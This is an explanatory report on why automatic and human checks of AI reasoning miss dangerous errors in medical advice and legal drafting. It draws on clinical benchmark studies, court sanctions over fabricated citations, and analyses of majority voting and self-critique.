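# Unverified AI Reasoning in Medicine and Law: Why Error Checks Miss Dangerous Mistakes and What Deployers Must Do

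## What unverified AI reasoning is and how a check can fail silently

Large language models are programs that generate text, and many current ones work through a problem in writing before they answer it. In this text, called the reasoning trace, they list findings and weigh alternatives before settling on a diagnosis, a prescription or a legal argument. Doctors, lawyers and members of the public act on such answers every day, and some of the answers are wrong. A checker is any automatic or human procedure meant to catch errors in a model's reasoning or answer before they do damage. Researchers developed most automatic checkers on mathematics and general question answering, where a reference answer usually exists, but clinics and law offices seldom have one.

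### What the tools do

Clinicians ask chat-style tools for advice on diagnosis and treatment. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note that the doctor signs. Record-handling agents search a patient's electronic record, fill in forms and prepare orders, with little supervision between steps. Law offices use AI mostly for research and drafting. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) describes lawyers and staff who use it to write first drafts, summarize files or condense long email chains.

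The firmest figures on use come from the records of OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the tool's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the 270 million queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least likely to notice a bad answer.

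Surveys suggest the same, though they rely on self-reports. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians had at least one AI tool in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were only aware of one. The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%, and 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least once a week.

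### When reasoning counts as unverified

AI reasoning is unverified when no independent person or source has confirmed it before someone acts on it. It may well be right. A model that rereads its own answer is not an independent check, because it still has the same gaps in its knowledge. A doctor who signs a recommendation because it seems plausible has not confirmed it either, unless she compares it with something outside the output, such as the chart or a dosing guideline.

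*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, while the models cannot reliably signal their own uncertainty. Whether an output was properly checked therefore depends on how one busy reader reviewed it.

A tool's good test score does not show that a particular answer is correct, because the score is an average over test questions. Those questions may also differ from real ones. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, point out that evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions, and much less on those that doctors ask in practice.

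A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is sound. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of medical reasoning traces with planted errors, gives an example of a trace that contains a made-up blood test result, relies on it for several steps and still reaches the right diagnosis. Someone who checks only the diagnosis will miss the error. If the trace then goes into the patient's record, the next doctor will see a result for a test that nobody ran.

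### Two examples

Both of these are invented, and both are ordinary.

An 81-year-old woman has a urinary infection. The model recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for five days, and its trace gives sound reasons: the drug suits the likely bacteria, the dose is standard, and she has no allergy to it. But the trace leaves out her kidney function. Nitrofurantoin reaches the bladder through the kidneys, so when they work poorly, the drug is less effective and more likely to have toxic effects. A blood result in her record would have shown the problem. Every sentence in the trace is true, but the recommendation may still harm her. This kidney example is an error of omission, meaning that the output leaves out something needed.

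A lawyer asks an AI model for authority that a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken. The model drafts a paragraph and cites an appeal court's decision. The case exists, and its name, court and year are correct. But the court ruled only on whether the landlord had served a notice in time, and it left the question of rent open. This miscited case is an error of commission, meaning that the output contains a false statement.

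### The families of checkers

Very different procedures go by the name of "checking":

- Voting puts the same question to a model several times and keeps the commonest answer.
- Self-critique has the model review its own output and revise it.
- Source look-up fetches guidelines, statutes or judgments so that the output can rest on them or face comparison with them.
- A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a reasoning trace as correct or incorrect.
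- An outcome reward model (ORM) is a model trained to score a complete answer.
- A judge model is a general language model with a prompt to review another model's output and flag problems.
- A rule-based check is a fixed program that tests a stated condition, such as whether the agent opened the kidney result before it ordered the drug.
- Confidence methods use signs of a model's certainty to pick out the answers that need a second look.
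- Human review puts a doctor, a lawyer or sometimes the patient or client in the position of last check.

These are poor substitutes for one another. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about sixty published results and found that each remedy for model errors tends to remove the cluster it targets and leave the rest. Running calculations as code, for instance, removes most arithmetic slips but leaves other kinds of error. The paper relies on other people's experiments, most of them outside medicine and law, but the two examples fit its finding. A program that confirms that cited cases exist will always pass the miscited case.

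### How to measure a checker

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them contain an error. A checker flags 80 of the faulty ones and misses the other 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 correct ones. Its recall, the share of faulty recommendations it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations it flags, is 5%.

Recall and the false-alarm rate, which together make up a checker's operating point, mean little separately, since a checker that flagged everything would have perfect recall. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of judge models that review clinical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) call detection usable only when recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance and the false-alarm rate is 10% or below. The 10% limit is their judgement of what would be workable in a real service, and a busy ward might need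 a lower one.

Many checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. A stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. This tradeoff is better when the scores for faulty outputs differ more from the scores for correct ones, a property called separability. The usual measure of separability is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a checker with an AUC of 0.5 flags 30% of the faulty outputs, it will also flag about 30% of the correct ones.

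"Calibration" has two easily confused meanings here. One is confidence calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model has good confidence calibration, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But a model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets nine in ten right has perfect confidence calibration, even though its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

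Domain-specific calibration means testing and adjusting a checker for the errors, case mix and costs of the task a hospital or firm will use it for. That task is narrower than "medicine" or "law". Arbuzov and colleagues treat reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction and reviewing contracts from several as different settings, because changing the inputs, the sources or the standard of acceptance can change which errors appear.

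### Silent failure

A checker fails silently when it misses a kind of error while its overall score stays good and no alarm goes off. The arithmetic is simple. Overall recall is a weighted average,

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of errors that belong to type $i$ and $r_i$ is the checker's recall on that type. Take a test set with 2,000 errors, of which 95% are numerical slips and 5% are missed safety checks like the one in the kidney example. The checker catches 97% of the first type and 10% of the second.

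| Type of error | Errors | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical slip | 1,900 | 97% | 1,843 | 57 |
| Missed safety check | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| All | 2,000 | about 93% | 1,853 | 147 |

Missed safety checks make up 5% of all errors but more than 60% of those the checker fails to catch. A vendor could still truthfully advertise 93% overall recall. If the checker went from catching few of these errors to catching none, overall recall would fall by half a percentage point, which most people would attribute to noise.

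Overall recall also depends on the mix of errors in the test. If the same checker were used on a ward with many elderly patients, where missed safety checks might make up 30% of the errors, its overall recall would drop to 71%. A smaller test also makes recall on missed safety checks harder to estimate. If only ten of 200 errors were missed safety checks and the checker caught one, its true recall on that type of error could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

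Daily use seldom corrects a mistaken impression of how well a check works. A false alarm interrupts someone, who may complain, but an error that passes the check looks the same as a correct output. Nobody goes back to it until a patient falls ill or opposing counsel reads the cited case.

The figures in the table are made up, but the pattern occurs in practice. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on medical errors and found that missed safety checks were still among the types it caught least often. They recommend reporting results by error type and operating point rather than as a single score.

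Checks can fail silently in mathematics too. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four programs that mark answers to mathematical problems, partly by giving them answers that were wrong by exactly one. One program accepted 16% of these. It rejected every such answer when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the true value was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. An error of one falls within that tolerance once the true value reaches 10,000.

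### A wrong threshold or a missing signal

A checker might miss most errors of some type for two reasons. The threshold for flagging an output may be in the wrong place, so that faulty outputs score as more suspicious than correct ones but not enough to be flagged. Or the checker may have no signal for that error, so that faulty and correct outputs score alike. Recalibration can fix a wrong threshold, but if the signal is missing, the deployer (the hospital, firm or other body that puts the tool into use) needs a different checker, often one with access to information the first one lacked.

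Xin's program had a wrong threshold, which a stricter tolerance for whole numbers would fix. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case. The researchers computed scores from a language model's internal activity and tested how well they identified wrong answers in multiplication, historical dates and word counting. For the largest errors, one score had AUCs of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.65 when the three subjects were tested separately, but 0.60 when they were pooled. The score's normal level differed by subject, so no single threshold could suit all three. When the researchers compared each answer's score with the scores of slightly altered versions of the same answer, the pooled AUC for the smallest errors rose from 0.55 to 0.89. They altered the answers by adding or subtracting a small number, which has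 no obvious counterpart for a treatment plan.

A threshold can also fail when the frequency of errors changes. *HalluScan* (2026) took thresholds tuned on subjects where models were mostly wrong and applied them to common-sense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were wrong. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are justified, was 0.06. Flagging every answer would have scored about 0.05. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, and F1 falls whenever errors are rare, even if the checker is no worse. Still, thresholds tuned on mostly wrong answers are clearly a poor guide when errors are rare.

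*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives the clearest example of a missing signal. It compared judge models with clinicians on whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. On one of its two collections of answers, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, and the scores for complete and incomplete answers had nearly identical distributions, so no threshold could separate them well. A program that only confirms that cases exist has the same problem with the miscited case, because it gives the same result for a case cited correctly and a case cited for something it never decided. To tell them apart, the program would need the text of the judgment and a way to compare it with the claim.

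A deployer cannot tell from overall recall which of the two problems a check has. To find out, someone has to collect known errors of one type, mix them with correct outputs from the same task, and see whether the errors and the correct outputs get different scores. Fox and colleagues found both problems in one study. None of the thresholds they set on constructed notes carried over to real notes from commercial scribes, but one of their methods still beat the ordinary judge models after they reset its threshold. A new threshold did little to help the ordinary judge models catch missing facts, because notes that left out something important scored much the same as complete ones.

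## The errors that do harm in medicine and in law

A calculation error is the easiest kind to check, because everything the checker needs is on the page and anyone who redoes the sum gets the same answer. The errors that injure patients or lose cases can seldom be checked this way. In both the kidney example and the miscited case, the fact that exposes the error is outside the model's text, so a checker that sees only the text can't catch the error.

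Two studies give a fair idea of how often language models make such errors on medical cases drawn from real patients. The evidence for law is thinner, and much of it comes from court decisions about errors that someone happened to notice.

### Severe errors in medical advice

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark to measure how often a doctor who followed a model's advice exactly could seriously harm a patient. They began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies from the record alone. From these they chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details such as ages and test values so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten further changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical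 history. The 100 cases and their 1,000 variants make up the benchmark's 1,100 tasks.

To grade the answers, the researchers needed a list of things a doctor might do in each case. Eight language models proposed good and bad options, which the researchers merged into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a urine culture. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. The rating determines what counts as an error:

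| Rating of the action | If the advice includes it | If the advice leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe error of commission | No error |
| 2 | Moderate error of commission | No error |
| 3 | Mild error of commission | No error |
| 4 to 6 | No error | No error |
| 7 | No error | Mild error of omission |
| 8 | No error | Moderate error of omission |
| 9 | No error | Severe error of omission |

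An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it got a lower grade. A language model compared each answer with the list of actions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with doctors was 0.80, and the doctors' agreement with one another was 0.78.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist before giving her any more. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, although it reads like careful advice, with a monitoring schedule and a warning that the reaction could come back worse.

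The researchers report that the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share tended to be larger for weaker models.

For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. This adviser can err only by omission, so about 37% of cases must include at least one action that all three doctors thought would be severely harmful to leave out. If about four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, that model left out something essential in roughly half of those cases.

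The best models also scored higher than generalist doctors on the same cases, even when the doctors had a model to consult. This is a good argument for using the models where specialists are scarce. But people who check the answers also have more reason to trust a better model, even when its answer is incomplete, and an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, even though specialists had chosen changes that should not affect the advice. Performance dropped less for the clinical tools than for the general models. A deployer that tests a tool only on tidy case descriptions will probably underestimate its errors.

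None of these percentages is a rate of actual injury. The grading was strict, and raters often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but did not state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange without being told. This probably inflates the totals, but it doesn't seem to explain the main findings, since leaving out any one category of action changed the conclusions little. The case mix is a bigger limitation for a deployer. Most cases were puzzling but non-urgent outpatient questions, and most raters came from academic hospitals. An emergency department could see quite different errors.

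### Right facts, wrong patient

A model can detect a problem with a patient's treatment and still propose the wrong remedy. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) measured the two abilities separately in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, the coded health records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model had to list any problems with each patient's medicines and recommend fixes. It had no access to prescribing guides or other reference works.

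The researchers selected 300 patients, 100 of whom met at least one standard indicator of unsafe prescribing. Another 100 met none but were similar to the first group in age, sex, prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor. The last 100 came from the remaining patients who met no indicator. The researchers then excluded patients with poor data, which left 277. An experienced clinician reviewed the same records as the model, judged each problem and remedy it had proposed, and looked for problems it had missed.

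The model did worse on harder questions. It flagged every patient in whom the clinician found a problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of the others, but it got all the problems and remedies right in only 46.9% of patients. A hospital that tested only whether the model flags the right patients would record perfect recall and not find out how often the model's advice was wrong or incomplete.

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Errors of context outnumbered factual errors six to one. They included cases where the model was overconfident about an uncertain record, applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient, or misunderstood how the health service delivers care.

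An invented example shows why such errors are hard to catch. A guideline recommends a second drug for patients whose blood pressure stays above a certain level, and the model recommends one for an 88-year-old woman whose pressure is above that level. The guideline is real and the model has quoted it correctly. But she has fallen twice since her doctor last raised her dose, and another drug may well cause a third fall. A checker that compares each statement with the guideline will approve the recommendation. In the NHS study, a perfect checker of that kind would have caught about one failure in seven.

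The 46.9% would not hold for an ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many complex patients. The perfect recall is also less certain than it looks, because one clinician made all the judgements with the model's answer in view and may have missed some of the same problems as the model. The model is more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers saw the same kinds of failure in the other models they tried, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one model.

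The most common dangerous error also depends on the task. Normand and colleagues cite a study of consultation notes written by language models, in which invented content was far more likely than omissions to matter clinically. This finding differs from NOHARM's because the tasks differ. A note records what has already happened, so a false entry can mislead everyone who reads it later. Advice has to cover what should happen next, so there is more to leave out. A hospital that buys both an AI scribe and an advice tool can't assume that one checker will suit both.

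### Kinds of legal error

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts AI's legal mistakes into four categories by what it takes to catch them: fake citations, misstated cases, bad law and weak arguments. She writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The table below divides these categories further and adds errors that may leave no sign in the filing.

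| Error | Example | Does a database lookup catch it? | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A decision that no court ever gave | Yes, if the database covers the court | The citation |
| Real case, invented quotation | A sentence in quotation marks that the judge never wrote | Only if it searches the full text | The text of the judgment |
| Real case, misdescribed | The ruling on notice, cited for a right to withhold rent | No | A careful reading of the judgment |
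| Overruled authority | A decision that a higher court has set aside | Only if it includes the case's later history | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A Texas ruling cited as binding in Ohio | Partly: it shows the court but not whom the ruling binds | Knowledge of which rulings bind which courts |
| Missed counter-authority | An unfavourable appeal decision that the draft never mentions | No | A separate search of the law |
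| Missed deadline or dropped argument | A claim filed a week late | No | The case file, the court's rules and the client's aims |

The errors further down generally take more knowledge to find, but they are not always more serious. An invented case can ruin a lawyer's reputation, yet opposing counsel can expose it in a minute. A missed deadline can end a client's claim, and looking up the cases in the filing won't reveal it.

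The simplest check is a lookup like CourtListener's, which, according to Hicks, compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. A flag doesn't prove that a case is invented, since a real decision might be missing from the database.

Several of these errors have reached the courts. The best-known invented cases are those in *Mata v. Avianca*, for which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023. More recently, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), a barrister in a $21 million High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a senior judge. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a reply brief with quotations and assertions that the case law did not support.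 In Delaware, Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* (2025) that some of the authorities cited in a motion to compel discovery did not support the propositions for which they were cited.

Errors near the bottom of the table rarely lead to a ruling about AI, so the evidence for them comes mainly from tests. Hicks describes one by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. No lookup in the table would catch the first two errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put hallucination rates at 17% to 33% even for tools built for legal research.

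### What the count of court decisions leaves out

The most quoted figure for legal errors comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Charlotin says his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so the counts are a poor guide to how countries compare.

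Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

Charlotin's count therefore includes an error only if it appears in a court document rather than in a contract or a letter of advice. The opponent or the judge must also notice it, and the judge must discuss it in a decision that Charlotin can find. If the parties settle first, there may be no decision.

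Invented cases get through these stages more easily than other errors because anyone can show that a case does not exist. Showing that a lawyer misdescribed a real case takes an argument, and judges may attribute the error to ordinary bad advocacy. When AI misses a contrary authority, nothing in the filing suggests that AI was used. The database therefore contains mostly invented cases, which is weak evidence that they are the most common error and no evidence that they do the most harm.

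New cases have been declining. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible for invented citations. Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The total grew by 150 after 10 October, but at most 117 of those cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 belong to earlier quarters. Errors could also be shifting from invented cases to misdescribed ones, which would lower the count even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

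Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered, so he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. He may be right about invented citations. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. It also provides very little evidence about the errors in the other rows of the table.

British counts depend heavily on how a case is defined. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 entries in October by including suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. Lee provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms, but warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

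The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, but its search covered undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, as well as invented law. A citation check would have found nothing wrong with the victim statement in one case that Bot Mutiny describes, where a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into a statement that would make a judge weep.

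### A correction that kept the error

A 2026 Delaware case about the advance payment of legal fees shows how an error can move down the table while a lawyer is supposedly fixing it. The main source is Vice Chancellor Will's order of 1 July 2026 in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*

On 22 January the plaintiffs filed a brief. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied the next day, admitting that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, which still included the false statements of law but without the quotation marks around them.

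When the defendants objected again, the lawyer complained that they should have raised the matter with him before going to the court. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

Will notes, for example, that the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision, for the idea that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organizations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of a company's money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

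The correction removed the quotation marks, which made this kind of error harder to catch. A program can search the full text of a judgment for quoted words and flag any that are missing, but a paraphrase gives it no exact words to look for. After the correction, the only way to find the error was to read the judgment and compare it with the claim.

The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm.

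Other lawyers have made things worse with a second filing. Masnick (2026) describes a corrected brief from lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation that contained more fake cases. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning that the errors came from an AI platform. After a tool or a person corrects a flagged error, the deployer should therefore check the corrected text from scratch rather than only confirm that the original flag is gone.

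### Disputed answers and uneven costs

In both medicine and law, some errors are omissions. When a model fails to recommend an essential test or a brief fails to mention an adverse decision, the text contains no sentence to flag. Other errors misapply real sources, as happened with the blood pressure guideline and *Perconti*.

In both fields it is also hard to establish the correct answers to check against. Normand and colleagues had hoped that health records would show which patients really had a medication problem. But patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that doctors had coded as finding an issue, and after 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The codes were therefore useless as a standard, and the researchers had to rely on a clinician's judgement instead. Even the overall harm from medication errors is very uncertain, with the UK estimates they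 quote ranging from 1,700 to 22,000 deaths a year.

The doctors in Wu and colleagues' study agreed well, giving ratings within two points of one another on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But the researchers had kept only cases in which every specialist reviewer approved the recommendations. Agreement would probably be lower in a hospital, which can't choose its cases.

In law, the two sides often disagree about whether a precedent supports an argument. A judge may settle the question, but usually much later. In the Delaware case, the defendants pointed out the remaining misdescriptions in January, and the court discussed them in an order in July. Many judgments never settle the question, because the judge decides the case on another ground. A firm that waits for courts to tell it which of its AI-drafted arguments were wrong will get few answers, most of them after the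 tool has changed.

Some errors do much more harm than others. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). The Delaware plaintiffs won too. But a New York judge quoted in the same report warned that such blunders waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. A missed deadline can lose the client the case. In medicine, leaving out the kidney test may put a patient in hospital, whereas leaving out advice about diet may make no difference.

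A simple count of errors does not show this. In their main NOHARM score, Wu and colleagues give a moderate error eight times the weight of a mild one, and a severe error 24 times. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, 80 mild, 15 moderate and 5 severe, and a checker catches all but the severe ones. Its recall is 95%. With these weights, the errors add up to 320 points and the checker catches 200 of them, so its weighted recall is only 62.5%.

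The choice of weights matters a great deal. The researchers chose NOHARM's weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, and the weights do not measure harm. A hospital or law firm would have to decide for itself how many trivial errors it would accept in exchange for catching one that could kill a patient or lose a case.

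## Voting, self-critique and looking up sources

Vendors commonly build three corrections into their tools: majority voting, self-critique and looking up sources. Majority voting runs the same model again, and self-critique has the model review its own output, so neither adds an outside fact, such as a blood result or the wording of a judgment. Looking up sources does add outside information, but the tool still has to fetch the right document and apply it to the right patient or client.

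### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers from a model, with enough randomness that the reasoning traces differ, and keeps the most common one. It works best on multiple-choice questions. Two good treatment plans rarely match item for item, so a tool that votes on plans first has to break them into separate recommendations.

Suppose each of five answers is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of the five answers are:

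$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5 = 0.205+0.410+0.328 \approx 0.94$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But the gain disappears if the five answers always share the same errors. A model that has learned an outdated dose will probably give it every time, and if all its errors are like that, voting will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single answer. Real models fall somewhere in between. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time to 15% of questions and its other errors are independent, voting raises its accuracy from 80% to only about 85%. Nearly all the remaining errors are unanimous, so disagreement among the answers won't reveal them.

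Voting can even make an omission more likely. Suppose each of five traces in the kidney example independently has a 30% chance of mentioning kidney function. The chance that at least three mention it is 16%, so a tool that keeps what the majority recommends would omit the kidney check more often than a single answer would.

The same thing happens whenever a model's most likely answer is wrong, because taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with 64-sample votes on hard science questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another, according to Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*.

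Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer exam-style medical questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers (100 of 746) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors on both sets, but the comparison suggests that unanimous answers are least reliable on the hardest questions, where users most need a warning.

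The system that Wang and colleagues studied generated eight answers to each question. When they disagreed, it fetched documents and voted again, for up to eight rounds, until all eight matched. Nearly every question ended in agreement, so the final vote barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.51. The first vote was more informative, with an AUC of 0.68. Answers that reached agreement only in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time. If a vendor advertises that several AI agents must agree before its tool answers, a buyer should ask how often they agree on the first vote.

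Polling different models improves accuracy, but shared errors limit the gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models that had no access to sources. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, and the researchers conclude that voting does not help. That is a little harsh, because the vote did much better than the models' average of about 75%. But if their errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models of that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

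A single bad step can make the majority answer wrong. In an example from *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), a model had to apply a statute to a family, and its votes split 8 to 4 in favor of the wrong answer. Both sides relied on the same statute and facts. The majority's reasoning described Bob as Alice's uncle and so put Alice in the role of the taxpayer. The minority's reasoning described Alice as the daughter of Bob's brother and reached the right answer.

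Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, using questions in mathematics, science and general academic subjects. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. However, the share of questions that a model got right less than half the time fell by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting was about as useful as with reasoning off, relative to the room left for improvement. For deployers, reasoning therefore makes a model easier to trust but also makes disagreement between its samples a weaker warning sign of error.

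### Self-critique

A tool with self-critique gives the model only the original question, its first answer and an instruction to look for mistakes. The model then keeps that answer or writes a new one.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, found self-correction more promising in tasks with reliable outside feedback and in models fine-tuned for it on a large scale.

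Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Some gains were large. Revision raised one small model's accuracy on the arithmetic questions from 17% to 43%, although the model also changed 19% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

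Whether revision pays depends on how good the model was to begin with. If $A$ is its initial accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers it repairs and $h$ the share of correct answers it spoils, then its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A\,h.$$

On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its correct ones wrong. But its accuracy started at 89%, so it had far more correct answers to get wrong, and its accuracy fell by about one point. At the same two rates, a model that started at 60% would gain about 11 points, and one that started at 95% would lose more than three. A vendor's demonstration that self-critique improved an older, weaker model is therefore poor evidence that it will improve the current one.

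The formula also gives every answer equal weight. In a clinic, a review that fixes several vague follow-up instructions but removes one correct drug warning could do more harm than good. Instructions that push the model to find fault may add to the risk. Zhang compared five review prompts on the reading questions, and all five lowered accuracy on average, with the neutral prompt lowering it the least.

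Self-critique works best when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula is true. A proposed solution is much easier to check than to find. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the puzzle from 76% to 94% without making any correct answer wrong. On expert-level exam questions, which offer no such test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one point.

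Reasoning models often reconsider a step before they answer, which may leave fewer errors for a separate review to find. Zhang's results for such models vary by task. On causal inference, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 301 wrong answers and made 50 right answers wrong. On arithmetic, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 and made 31 wrong, though a length limit cut off about half of its first traces. A deployer would have to count both kinds of change on its own task, since knowing that a model is a reasoning model isn't enough to predict either count.

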